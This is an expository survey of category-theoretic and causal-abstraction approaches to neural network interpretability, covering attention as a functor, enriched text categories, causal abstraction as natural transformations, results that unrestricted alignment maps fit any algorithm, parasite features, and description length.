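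### Attention without softmax

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) studies the linear parts of attention and leaves out softmax. Its main theorem is that the query, key and value maps of one attention head form a single parametrised linear map, which induces a functor from the category of vector spaces to itself. A second theorem identifies stacked attention layers with the free monad on this functor, roughly the most general structure generated by repeating it. O'Neill also proves that the three maps are equivariant under reordering of the tokens, because each map acts on one token at a time.

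The theorems assume sequences of a fixed length and exclude layer normalisation and softmax. The free monad repeats one functor, whereas most transformers learn different weights for each layer. Treating attention scores as linear is also a problem, because a score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the activations. Doubling all the activations therefore multiplies every score by four, whereas a linear map would only double it.

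The statements hold for any query, key and value matrices, including random ones.

O'Neill then translates circuits into this language. An induction head, for example, becomes a composite of parametrised maps from two layers. But the translation works for every path through the network, whether or not it does anything useful. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer, so there are 13¹² (about 23 trillion) paths through the attention layers. The difficult part of circuit analysis is finding the few that matter for a task, which takes measurements on the trained weights.

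### Text weighted by probability

Bradley and colleagues (2022) built a category out of text. Mahadevan (2025), in *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet*, gives their definitions and theorems. The objects are strings, and each set of arrows from x to y is replaced by a number between 0 and 1, the probability that x continues as y. A category that has numbers or other values in place of sets of arrows is called an enriched category. Composition becomes the rule that the number from x to y times the number from y to z is at most the number from x to z. Suppose "I am" continues as "I am flying" with probability 0.2, and "I am flying" continues as "I am flying to San Diego" with probability 0.05. Then "I am" continues as "I am flying to San Diego" with probability 0.01.

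Bradley and colleagues represent the meaning of a string by the list of probabilities of all its continuations. Their main theorem, a version of the classical Yoneda lemma, is that these lists preserve the relations between strings. For example, if "I am" continues as "I am flying" with probability 0.2, then any text that begins with "I am flying" is 0.2 times as probable given "I am" as it is given "I am flying". Comparing the two lists therefore recovers the probability of 0.2.

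The theorem needs only probabilities that multiply in the usual way, which a table of word counts or a language model with random weights can supply. Training changes these probabilities, so a trained model's category might contain interesting facts about language, but the theorem holds with or without training. The construction also uses only the model's outputs, so two models with the same probabilities yield the same category even if their internals are completely different. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also deliberately disregard internals and compare how people and language models get from a question to claims about the world.

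### Paraphrases and truth values

"Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" mean the same thing, but no string begins with both, so their lists of continuations have nothing in common. In a paper on paraphrases, Mahadevan tries to solve this problem by treating paraphrases as equivalent in a sense similar to that of homotopy theory, the branch of topology that treats two shapes as equivalent if one can be continuously deformed into the other.

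The main theorem is that categories built from a language model's tokens and probabilities are model categories. A model category (the name is unrelated to language models) is a category with three chosen classes of arrows that satisfy several strong conditions. Arrows in one class, the weak equivalences, connect objects that are treated as the same for practical purposes.

Mahadevan gives only a sketch of a proof, and it has a serious gap, so the general theorem should count as unproved. The sketch relies on the fact that simplicial sets, which are shapes assembled from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, together form a model category. Turning the language category into a simplicial set makes it one object in that model category, but doesn't show that the language category is itself a model category. The proof also requires a property that the simplicial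 set has only if every arrow in the language category is reversible. The step from "I am" to "I am flying" is not reversible, though paraphrases may be. Mahadevan raises this second difficulty, restricts the claim at one point to texts that paraphrase each other, and admits to glossing over some subtleties.

The argument does not depend on training, so it would apply equally to a model with random weights. It also does not determine which strings are paraphrases. One could investigate that without a model category, by comparing a model's predictions after each string. Mahadevan notes that language models usually give different predictions where the predictions should be the same.

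Mahadevan's other paper claims that the functions transformers can compute form a topos, a category that resembles the category of sets and has its own internal logic. Its objects are functions between token sequences, and its arrows are commuting squares. The logic has three truth values, which describe how an input to a model can relate to a smaller model contained in it. The input can belong to the smaller model, lie outside it but still lead to one of its outputs, or lie outside it and lead to none of them.

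The proof combines two established results. Functions between arbitrary sets form a topos, and transformers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of sequences as closely as one likes. But approximation is not enough, because a topos needs squares that commute exactly. Rational numbers can similarly approximate every real number, but none of them solves x² = 2, which has a real solution. A topos also needs an object of truth values. In the topos of functions, this object is a function between two small finite sets, and Mahadevan does not show how a transformer would implement it exactly.

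Even a repaired theorem would describe the collection of all transformer functions. It would not distinguish a trained model from a random one, since each would be an object in that collection. Mahadevan mainly wants to use the topos to design new architectures, such as models connected in the shape of a cube, and leaves their empirical evaluation to future work.

### Architectures as theories

Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, treat an architecture as a theory in the logical sense, a set of axioms. A model of a theory is any structure that satisfies its axioms, as the clock satisfies the axioms for a group. Their main theorem is that every dense feed-forward architecture has a theory whose models are the networks with that architecture. A functor connects this theory to a simpler theory of datasets, and running a network on all possible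 inputs corresponds to composing with this functor.

A second theorem adds equations between weights, or between a weight and a fixed number. For example, adding b = c and a = d to the theory of a two-input linear layer gives the two-pixel layer described above. Both theorems assume floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many, and the second allows only finitely many equations.

Any weights, including random ones, satisfy the axioms by definition. If a number format has 256 possible values, a layer with one weight and one bias has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible settings, and training selects one of them. Pugh and colleagues would like to describe this selection with a categorical construction called a Kan extension, but they concede that the arrows in their current framework are probably unsuitable for this. They interpret an architecture as a hypothesis about the structure of the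 data.

### Can architecture limit what a network learns?

A defender of this work can accept that all the theorems hold at random weights and still consider them useful for interpretation, because researchers do not have to look for any internal structures that an architecture makes impossible.

A convolutional layer on a ring of twelve inputs passes both the composition test and the naturality test with zero error before any training. If the input is 1 at the current hour and 0 everywhere else, moving the hour forward by three moves all the activations three places around the ring, whatever the weights are. Shifts also compose correctly, since a shift by three followed by a shift by four is a shift by seven.

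This limits what the layer can learn. It cannot contain a detector for 3 o'clock alone, because a neuron that responds to 3 at one position comes with a neuron that responds to 4 at the next, and so on around the ring. A researcher who understands one position therefore understands all twelve. But only the weights determine whether the layer copies the hour, marks the boundary between neighbouring hours, or erases the hour completely, as it does when all the weights are equal.

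The reply is weaker for language models. Without information about position, a transformer block that lets every token attend to every other is equivariant under reordering. The word "dog" would get the same activations in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and a previous-token head would be impossible. Language models avoid this by adding information about position or by letting tokens attend only to earlier ones. The approximation theorem behind Mahadevan's topos also weakens the reply, because if a sufficiently deep transformer can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, the general architecture excludes very little.

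A model of fixed size is more limited. Mahadevan cites results that transformers with finite precision cannot compute parity (whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones) for inputs of every length. If such a model seems to compute parity in a single pass, researchers can expect its method to fail on some longer input. The defenders have this kind of constraint in mind, but it comes from the theory of computation, not from category theory.

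## Causal abstraction written as a natural transformation

Unlike the theorems about architectures and text, which hold for any weights, causal abstraction relates one particular network to one particular algorithm, and retraining the network can destroy the relation. Category theory comes closest to circuit analysis here, because interpretability researchers already write the central condition of causal abstraction as a commuting square, and category theorists have recently turned that square into a natural transformation.

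### The square without categories

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the possible values of each, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. In a network, the variables are neurons and the mechanisms are weighted sums followed by a fixed function. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms, most simply by holding a variable at a constant.

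Comparing the two models takes two translations. The alignment map τ turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Another map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is that every intervention i that ω covers satisfies

τ(the network's state under i) = the algorithm's state under ω(i).

In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers on a 12-hour clock, the intervention sets a group of neurons to the values they have on the input 5, 6, 1. The map ω turns this into "set S to 11", where S is the sum of the first two numbers. The condition holds if the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

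In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and its own alignment map, and the groups do not overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment can be broken into three steps: ignore the neurons outside the groups, merge each group into a single variable, and merge the values that mean the same thing. For example, many patterns of activation might mean that S is 11.

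Features often spread over the same neurons, so the groups of neurons assigned to them would overlap. To avoid this, Geiger and colleagues first change coordinates with an invertible map, such as a rotation, and then group the new coordinates. They also define features as modular when setting two different features has the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice has the same result as the second setting alone.

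Many interpretability methods then differ mainly in the size of the algorithm they compare with the network. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, compares only inputs and outputs, so an algorithm with two variables is enough to describe it. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen set of neurons, which adds a third variable between the input and the output. Activation patching is another name for an interchange intervention. This common description makes it clear, for instance, that LIME cannot distinguish two networks that behave identically but work differently inside.

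Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm and used code to confirm that it does. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³ (531,441) interchange interventions that take the activations for the two pairs from two other inputs.

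They also trained a network on the same task. Its weights did not show whether it used the algorithm, but a search found a rotation of one hidden layer that makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network. The result describes learned internals, although only for a small network on an artificial task, and it does not rely on category theory.

The match is usually imperfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

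### A functor for each model

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) starts from the graph of a causal model, where each variable has incoming arrows from the variables its mechanism uses. The graph generates string diagrams with a wire for each variable and a box for each mechanism. A causal model is then a compositional model, and for a neural network, the model's functor assigns a function to each box.

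An abstraction then consists of

- a functor ι from the algorithm's diagrams to the network's diagrams, which specifies the neurons that stand for each variable and the piece of the network that stands for each box
- a natural transformation τ, which is a family of alignment maps with one for each variable.

The algorithm for the clock has a box that adds x₁ and x₂ to get S, and a box that adds S and x₃ to get the output. Suppose that a piece h of the network computes the activations of the neuron group from x₁ and x₂, and that the rest of the network, n, computes the output from the group and x₃. If the inputs and outputs need no translation, naturality comes down to two equations:

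τ(h(x₁, x₂)) = x₁ + x₂

n(g, x₃) = τ(g) + x₃

where g is any pattern of activations in the group. The equation for h means that the neurons encode the sum. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a quantity from activations, tests only this. The equation for n means that the rest of the network uses those neurons as the sum, and testing it takes an intervention. Two squares are enough here, because the two boxes generate all the algorithm's other diagrams.

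Englberger and Dhami also determine which coarse graphs can describe a given detailed graph. One can merge variables, or delete a variable and connect its parents directly to its children. A variable with arrows to two others cannot be deleted, because those two would then have a common cause missing from the graph. They prove that, with this restriction, the two operations give exactly the graphs whose interventions all correspond to interventions on the detailed graph.

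Otsuka and Saigo had already described abstraction with natural transformations in 2022, but their functor runs from the detailed graph to the coarse one. Englberger and Dhami object that this makes simple groupings awkward. Suppose a chain of variables A, B and C becomes a single variable that holds all three values. The 2022 definition then needs a map from A alone to the triple, but A does not determine B and C if the mechanisms involve chance. The definition also cannot describe a coarse model that leaves out B. Both cases are easy to describe if the functor runs from the coarse graph to the detailed one.

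### Circuits as submodels

Englberger and Dhami represent a task as a causal model with only an input and an output. This model is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. A circuit is an intermediate model, a submodel of the network that still has the task as an abstraction.

This definition misses a central part of circuit analysis, finding out which components matter. Suppose a network's output is 5h + 0.01k, where h and k are neurons that both depend on the input x. A researcher who suspects that k is unimportant would switch it off and see how much the output changes. Deleting k from the graph instead connects x directly to the output and moves the computation of k into the output's mechanism, so the output stays the same. Every submodel that keeps the original input and output therefore performs the task as well as the full network, and the definition gives no way to prefer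 a submodel built around h to one built around k.

Deleting variables has the same effect in Geiger and colleagues' theory, but they treat ablation, which switches components off, as a separate kind of intervention.

### Three concepts in a plane

Superposition is also a problem for the functor. The basic definition uses strict functors, for which the joint values of several wires are lists with one entry per wire, so each entry can be set independently. Englberger and Dhami consider a network that stores three concepts as three directions in a plane, where the concepts' strengths cannot all be set independently because the plane has only two coordinates. They propose describing this with a lax functor, which requires only a map, not necessarily invertible, from the list of separate values to the joint values.

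For example, the features at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on the dial have directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The map multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results. It loses information because strengths of 1, 0 and 0 give the same point, (0, 1), as strengths of 2, 1 and 1.

Interventions also interfere with each other. One can set a feature's reading to 1 by moving the activations along the feature's direction. The table shows the result of starting from (0, 0) and setting the features at 12 and 4 to 1 in turn.

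| Order | Final activations | Reading at 12 | Reading at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, then 4 | (1.30, 0.25) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4, then 12 | (0.87, 1.00) | 1 | 0.25 |

Each intervention partly undoes the one before, so these features are not modular in Geiger and colleagues' sense. If the directions were at right angles, both readings would be 1 regardless of the order of the interventions.

Englberger and Dhami describe a sparse autoencoder as the search for a model in which the concepts are independent again. They treat the network as a lax functor and the sparse-feature model as a strict functor, and the goal is for the sparse model to be a causal abstraction of the network. In the dial example, the sparse model has three separate strengths that one can set in any order, and the encoder is the alignment map.

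The naturality condition is a good description of what researchers want from a sparse autoencoder, but the autoencoder's training objective has no term for whether the network's later layers respond to an intervention as the sparse model predicts.

The dial also shows that an exact abstraction may be impossible. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings do too, and no point in the plane makes all of them positive. The sparse model allows all three features to be on at once, but no activations in the network correspond to that state. At best, the match holds only for combinations with few active features. Englberger and Dhami's main theorem does not help here because it assumes strict functors for both models.

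### Abstraction between queries

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, independently arrived at the idea of treating abstraction as a natural transformation and generalized it. They distinguish a model's components from its queries, the questions one can ask of it, such as what the output will be if some variable has a given value. In their summary, "abstractions are natural transformations between queries".

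One example, from earlier work on causality, is a petition with 99 voters. A campaign can run two advertisements that influence how people vote. The detailed model has a variable for each voter and one for the total number of yes votes. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and has a variable for the number of yes votes in each group and one for whether the petition passes. The alignment maps add up the votes in each group and check whether the total exceeds 49.

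Suppose we fix the number of yes votes in one group at 20, and the other groups produce 18 and 12. The coarse model adds these to get 50, so the petition passes. In the detailed model, we fix the group's 33 individual votes, 20 of them yes, and get the same result. There are about 573 million ways to choose which 20 people vote yes, and they all correspond to the same coarse intervention.

Lorenz and Tull therefore distinguish two kinds of abstraction by the direction in which queries translate:

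- In a downward abstraction, each coarse query has one detailed query. "Set this group's total" becomes "set these 33 votes", with the values left open.
- In an upward abstraction, many detailed queries can share a coarse one. Each of the 573 million specific interventions becomes "set this group's total to 20".

Filling in the open values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. Most papers define causal abstraction in the upward form, with specific values. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental in many cases, because it depends on which variables one sets, not on the values one gives them. They prove that constructive abstraction is exactly a downward abstraction for queries that set variables.

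Other choices of query give other definitions from the literature. Allowing variables to be set only to values that occur for some input gives interchange abstraction, which is weaker than constructive abstraction. A perfect score on interchange interventions therefore does not establish how the network would respond to activations that no input produces. Steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, can easily create such activations.

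### Matching the parts as well as the answers

A network can match an algorithm on every such query without containing a separate part for each of the algorithm's steps. The stronger relation, which Lorenz and Tull call component-level abstraction, requires a functor that sends each of the algorithm's boxes to a diagram of the network's boxes, and a commuting square for each of the algorithm's boxes.

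Suppose the clock network stores the sum S in two neurons, u = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and v = x₃, and computes the output as u − v + x₃, with all arithmetic modulo 12. The alignment map is τ(u, v) = u − v. On the input 3, 4, 2, the neurons hold 9 and 2, so S is 7 and the output is 9. On 5, 6, 1, they hold 0 and 1, so S is 11. Copying these two values into the first run gives an output of 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, which matches the algorithm's output when S is set to 11, since 11 + 2 = 1. The outputs match in this way for any values of u and v, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

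It is not a component-level abstraction. The algorithm's box for S takes only x₁ and x₂, so some part of the network would have to compute u and v from those two inputs alone. No part can, because both neurons also need x₃. Lorenz and Tull give an abstract example that fails for the same reason.

Their main theorem characterises the constructive abstractions that extend to the component level. For deterministic models such as neural networks, the condition depends only on how the neurons are wired and grouped. For any variable X of the algorithm, every path through the network from another variable's group of neurons to X's group must pass through the group of one of X's parents, the variables from which the algorithm computes X. In the example, the direct connection from x₃ to u breaks this rule. Probabilistic models must meet a stricter condition, because two variables might share a source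 of randomness that the coarse model treats as separate sources.

Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions meet the condition. For ordinary dense networks, the answer is probably no. Each neuron in a dense layer is connected to every input, and training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. If a step of an algorithm uses only some of the inputs, the neurons for that step will nearly always have a stray connection to the others. The trained network in the shapes task has this problem, since each pair check should depend on only two of the four shapes. To be useful for such networks, the condition would need an approximate version that tolerates weak connections.

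Englberger and Dhami state that their definition coincides with constructive abstraction for deterministic models. According to Lorenz and Tull, the definition needs "a necessary fix" and then corresponds to the stronger, component-level notion. If they are right, the corrected definition excludes networks like the one that stores S in u and v, so it does not coincide with constructive abstraction.

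### What the categorical version adds

Any gain so far is theoretical, since neither paper's argument relies on a trained network. Englberger and Dhami report no experiments, and Lorenz and Tull list definitions, theorems and an extension to quantum circuits as their contributions.

Both papers emphasise unification as the gain, but Geiger and colleagues already had much of it, including the commuting square, the changes of coordinates and a common description of interpretability methods. They also had a graded version of the commuting condition, which experiments need because real networks match algorithms only approximately. The categorical definitions, by contrast, are exact. Lorenz and Tull mention earlier work by Rischel and Weichwald that uses enriched categories to study how errors grow when one abstraction follows another, so category theory may also help with approximate matches.

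The new papers mostly unify competing definitions from research on causality, and some of the shorter proofs also benefit that field. For example, Englberger and Dhami show that the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observed data, remains valid on a coarse graph. Their proof takes about a paragraph per rule and covers deleted variables as well as merged ones. But the do-calculus is most useful when some causes are unobserved, and a researcher studying a neural network can observe every neuron.

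Englberger and Dhami also got a new definition by reversing the natural transformation. The usual direction merges values that have the same effect on later variables, whereas the reverse merges values that earlier variables affect in the same way. In the voter example, once the number of yes votes in a group is known, the advertisements provide no further information about who cast them. The definition is for probabilistic models, and its use for neural networks is unclear.

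Beckers and Halpern conjectured in 2019 that, under a few minor technical conditions, a broad class of abstractions is always constructive. Englberger and Dhami offer overlapping concepts like the three in the plane as counterexamples. This part of their argument is less convincing because they do not check those conditions, so the conjecture may still hold.

The component-level notion is the strongest candidate for an idea that category theory helped to find. The rule about paths can be stated without functors, but Lorenz and Tull arrived at it by asking for a natural transformation between components as well as between queries. The notion also identifies a real difference between networks. A circuit analyst who found u and v through interchange interventions might then look for the part of the network that adds x₁ and x₂, even though no such part exists.

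The notion could save work where it applies, because one can check each mechanism separately instead of trying combinations of interventions. In the hand-built network for the shapes task, the neurons for each pair take input only from that pair, so nine checks for each of the two pairs and 81 for the final comparison would be enough. That makes 99 checks, compared with more than half a million interchange interventions.

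A natural first experiment would use the trained version of that network, because Geiger and colleagues' rotation already identifies the directions that represent each pair check. A researcher could change the shapes in one pair, measure how far the activations for the other pair's check move, and test whether the size of that shift predicts errors that interchange intervention accuracy misses.

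## The proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm to any network

To show that a trained network checks each pair of shapes, Geiger and colleagues searched for a suitable rotation and found one. This would be weak evidence if a search could find a suitable map for every algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. In experiments, they even fitted algorithms to networks with random weights.

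### Five assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

- One could number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts or digital images.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead clearly to each possible output.
- The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm needs its own neuron, in an order that matches the algorithm's steps, and every layer needs a neuron to spare.
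- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The assumption that different inputs produce different activations may fail, because layers can lose information. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1. Two inputs could share their activations only if some weight happened to equal a particular value, which has probability zero when the weights come from a continuous distribution.

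The theorem covers interchange interventions. To perform one, researchers convert a layer's activations to the alignment map's coordinates, replace the coordinate that stands for one of the algorithm's variables with the value it takes on another input, and convert the result back.

### A roundabout way to add

Suppose a network adds two hours, x and y, on a 12-hour clock. Its hidden layer has two neurons, s = x + y and t = x. The output layer rounds s to the nearest hour, reduces it modulo 12 and ignores t.

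Now take a deliberately silly algorithm that first computes V = 2x and then outputs V − x + y. It gives the right answer on every input, but the network never doubles anything. The proof still produces a map that makes the algorithm fit:

1. Number the inputs by 12x + y and let both new coordinates equal this number. The input 3, 4 becomes (40, 40) and the input 5, 6 becomes (66, 66). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, and therefore V.
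2. Assign the left coordinate to V and copy it from the run on 5, 6 into the run on 3, 4. The result is (66, 40), which no input produces.
3. Work out what the algorithm gives under the same intervention. V is 10, while x and y are still 3 and 4, so the output is 10 − 3 + 4 = 11.
4. Choose unused activations for which the network outputs 11, such as s = 11 and t = 66.04, and let the map convert (66, 40) back into those.

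There are 144 × 143 = 20,592 mixed pairs like (66, 40). Each can have its own activations, because t can take any value without affecting the output. Without an intervention, (40, 40) still converts back into s = 7 and t = 3, so the network runs as before. The network now matches the algorithm after every interchange intervention.

The general proof follows the same steps. Even with infinitely many inputs, a single real number is enough to identify each input. Step 4 always has enough activations, because if some activations lead clearly to an output, so do all those close enough to them. The proof goes through the network layer by layer, and the spare neuron in each layer preserves the information that later steps need.

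In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers and does not guarantee that anyone could find the map from a limited amount of data, so experiments are needed to show whether this can happen in practice.

### Fitting maps to trained and untrained networks

The experiments use distributed alignment search, the method that produced the rotation in the shapes task. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the map to make the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new interventions.

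Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. One leaves the neurons as they are, one is linear and can only rotate or reflect the activations, and one is a reversible neural network, which can be highly non-linear.

The main task was a version of the shapes task with lists of four numbers in place of shapes. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which a researcher might take as evidence that the network no longer keeps the two checks separate there. Non-linear maps had nearly perfect scores in every layer, so they gave no evidence about where the checks happen. On untrained networks, the most complex map scored over 80% in its best run, compared with about 50% for guessing.

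One algorithm, which copies the first list into a variable before doing anything else, did not fit under any kind of map, and all of them scored about 50%. With 1.28 million training interventions, the non-linear map did not get above 55% even on the training data. With only 1,000, it got above 99% on the training data, so it could memorise 1,000 interventions but not 1.28 million.

All 1.28 million inputs tested had distinct activations, so the information was still in the network. But in the third layer, the closest activations were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.09 for inputs with different answers. So in practice a map of limited size cannot fit every algorithm.

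The other main task was indirect object identification. A text introduces Juana and Kristi, continues with "Kristi gave it to", and should end with "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the person named first or second. If researchers copy this variable from a text where the person named first is the giver, the model should answer "Kristi" instead. The score compares only the two names, so random guessing gives about 50% here too.

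Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. With random weights, non-linear maps scored 100% at every size. They could also align the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task, though the scores were lower than with random weights.

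In the 410-million model, the complexity of the map needed for a high score fell during training:

| Map | Score during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including at random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

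The model itself began to do the task only around step 3,000.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. Their results are probably due to the map computing the answer itself. Even with random weights, the activations contain the whole text, so gradient descent can train the map to work out the right name and then select activations that make the network output it.

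### Commuting squares with free coordinates

When alignment maps are unrestricted, a commuting square is no longer evidence about the network, just as with the lookup tables for changes to the clock. This applies to both ordinary causal abstraction and the categorical versions. Englberger and Dhami require a natural transformation between the algorithm and the network, but the theorem provides suitable maps for interchange interventions if one may first change the network's coordinates. Features that spread over many neurons usually require such a change.

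Lorenz and Tull's component-level abstraction is stricter. It rules out the map in the clock example, where the coordinate for V is 12x + y, because the algorithm computes V from x alone. But another map passes this test. Its coordinates are p = 2t and q = s − 2t, so p is 2x, q is y − x, and the output is p + q. In these coordinates, the network has the same parts as the silly algorithm, connected in the same way. Copying p = 10 from the run on 5, 6 into the run on 3, 4, where q is 1, gives 11, as it does in the algorithm.

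*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a circuit with the same peculiarity. It computes the answer to the shapes task in one step and also stores whether the first pair matches, but never uses it. A change of variables turns the circuit into the algorithm that checks both pairs.

They compare the theorem to the "triviality arguments" of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that under a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map does allow someone to control the output. But they add that an implementation may explain very little, and that a good explanation should predict what the network does in new situations.

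This position is consistent, but holding it means accepting the main point about evidence. In the clock example, one has to know the algorithm's answers to build the table that provides the control, so a perfect score shows nothing about the network beyond what one put into the map.

### Would linear maps be safe?

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as many researchers already do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), for example, looks for each variable in a small linear subspace of the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained language model with a non-linear representation, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. The Pythia results also favour linear maps, whose scores roughly followed what the model could do. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are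 preferable but say they cannot justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

The map with p and q is linear, however, and works by connecting the unused neuron t to the neuron s that controls the output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs form tight enough clusters.

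One of their tests used an invented grammar rule, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model they found a linear map with which changing the subject's gender changed the verb. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

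The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because people do add by carrying. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91 and involves a carry. If a researcher copies the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into this calculation, the answer should become 81. Researchers had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, using rotations, but they found one using the slightly richer map.

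Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the plane that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Nearly half of all two-digit sums have a carry from the ones digits, so accuracy should have fallen much more if the model relied on this plane. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is not a sensible way to add.

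They also suggest a way to recognise parasite features using the geometry as well as the score. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular subjects lie in the part of the plane that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the part that produces plural ones. For a parasite feature, the inputs differ along one diagonal and the outputs along the other.

Not everyone agrees that such combinations are spurious. Makelov and colleagues described a related "interpretability illusion" in 2023. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of this illusion. The objection has less force against the invented grammar rule, because an explanation in which gender controls the number of a verb is not desirable.

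Limiting how much a map can stretch the activations might exclude some parasite features. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that cannot stretch the activations. But rotations also satisfy this limit, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

Another idea is to restrict the algorithms to ones drawn from linguistic theory, as *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes. This would exclude the invented rule of grammar, but drawing algorithms from arithmetic in the same way would not exclude the carry.

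### Several perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a fixed behaviour. They found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and the same algorithm could do so in several subspaces of the network. Circuit analysis can therefore fail to identify a unique explanation even without an elaborate alignment map.

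Having several explanations is harmless if they differ only in detail. In the shapes task, an algorithm that checks both pairs is compatible with one that has a variable for the left pair only. The result matters when the explanations conflict over which steps the network takes, because a perfect score for one is not evidence against the others.

### New inputs, random weights and simpler maps

A standard split into training and test data is not enough to protect against overfitting here. The maps for untrained Pythia models scored 100% on interventions they had not been trained on, but failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the test data. Changing the names is a better test, but a map that fails it may be spurious or may only have needed more names to learn from.

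Evidence that good explanations pass such tests would be useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in a model and found that these variables helped predict its behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two others might be given prices in Turkish lira for the first time.

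An untrained copy of the network is a useful control because it shows how much of a score the map can achieve by itself. The eight-layer maps scored about 100% both before and after training, so their scores are no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Linear maps' scores differ much more between the trained and untrained networks. But the control would probably miss many parasite features, because training probably also produces the directions that steer a verb's number.

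Researchers could also penalize complex maps. The Pythia results offer some support for this, since one or two layers were eventually enough for the trained model. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who train probes debated the same question without settling it. Some proposed using description length, but even that might not detect parasite features, because the map used to find the carry in Llama adds only a two-by-two matrix, or four numbers, to an ordinary rotation.

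## Choosing between explanations by description length

Méloux and colleagues found that several conflicting explanations of a network can all pass the usual tests, so researchers need some other way to choose between them. Researchers also have to choose which parts an explanation refers to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders do not yield a unique set of features, and recommends treating the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis to test.

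An old rule is to prefer the shortest explanation. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by counting bits. Suppose someone wants to send a list of 1,000 hours on a 12-hour clock that follows the rule "add 3" except for ten misprints. Each hour takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so the plain list takes about 3,585 bits. It is cheaper to send the first hour and the step, which takes about 7 bits, and then correct the misprints. Each correction needs a position (10 bits) and an hour (3.6 bits), so the total is about 143 bits. In general,

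L(data) = L(model) + L(data given the model),

where L is the length in bits. The best model is the one with the smallest total.

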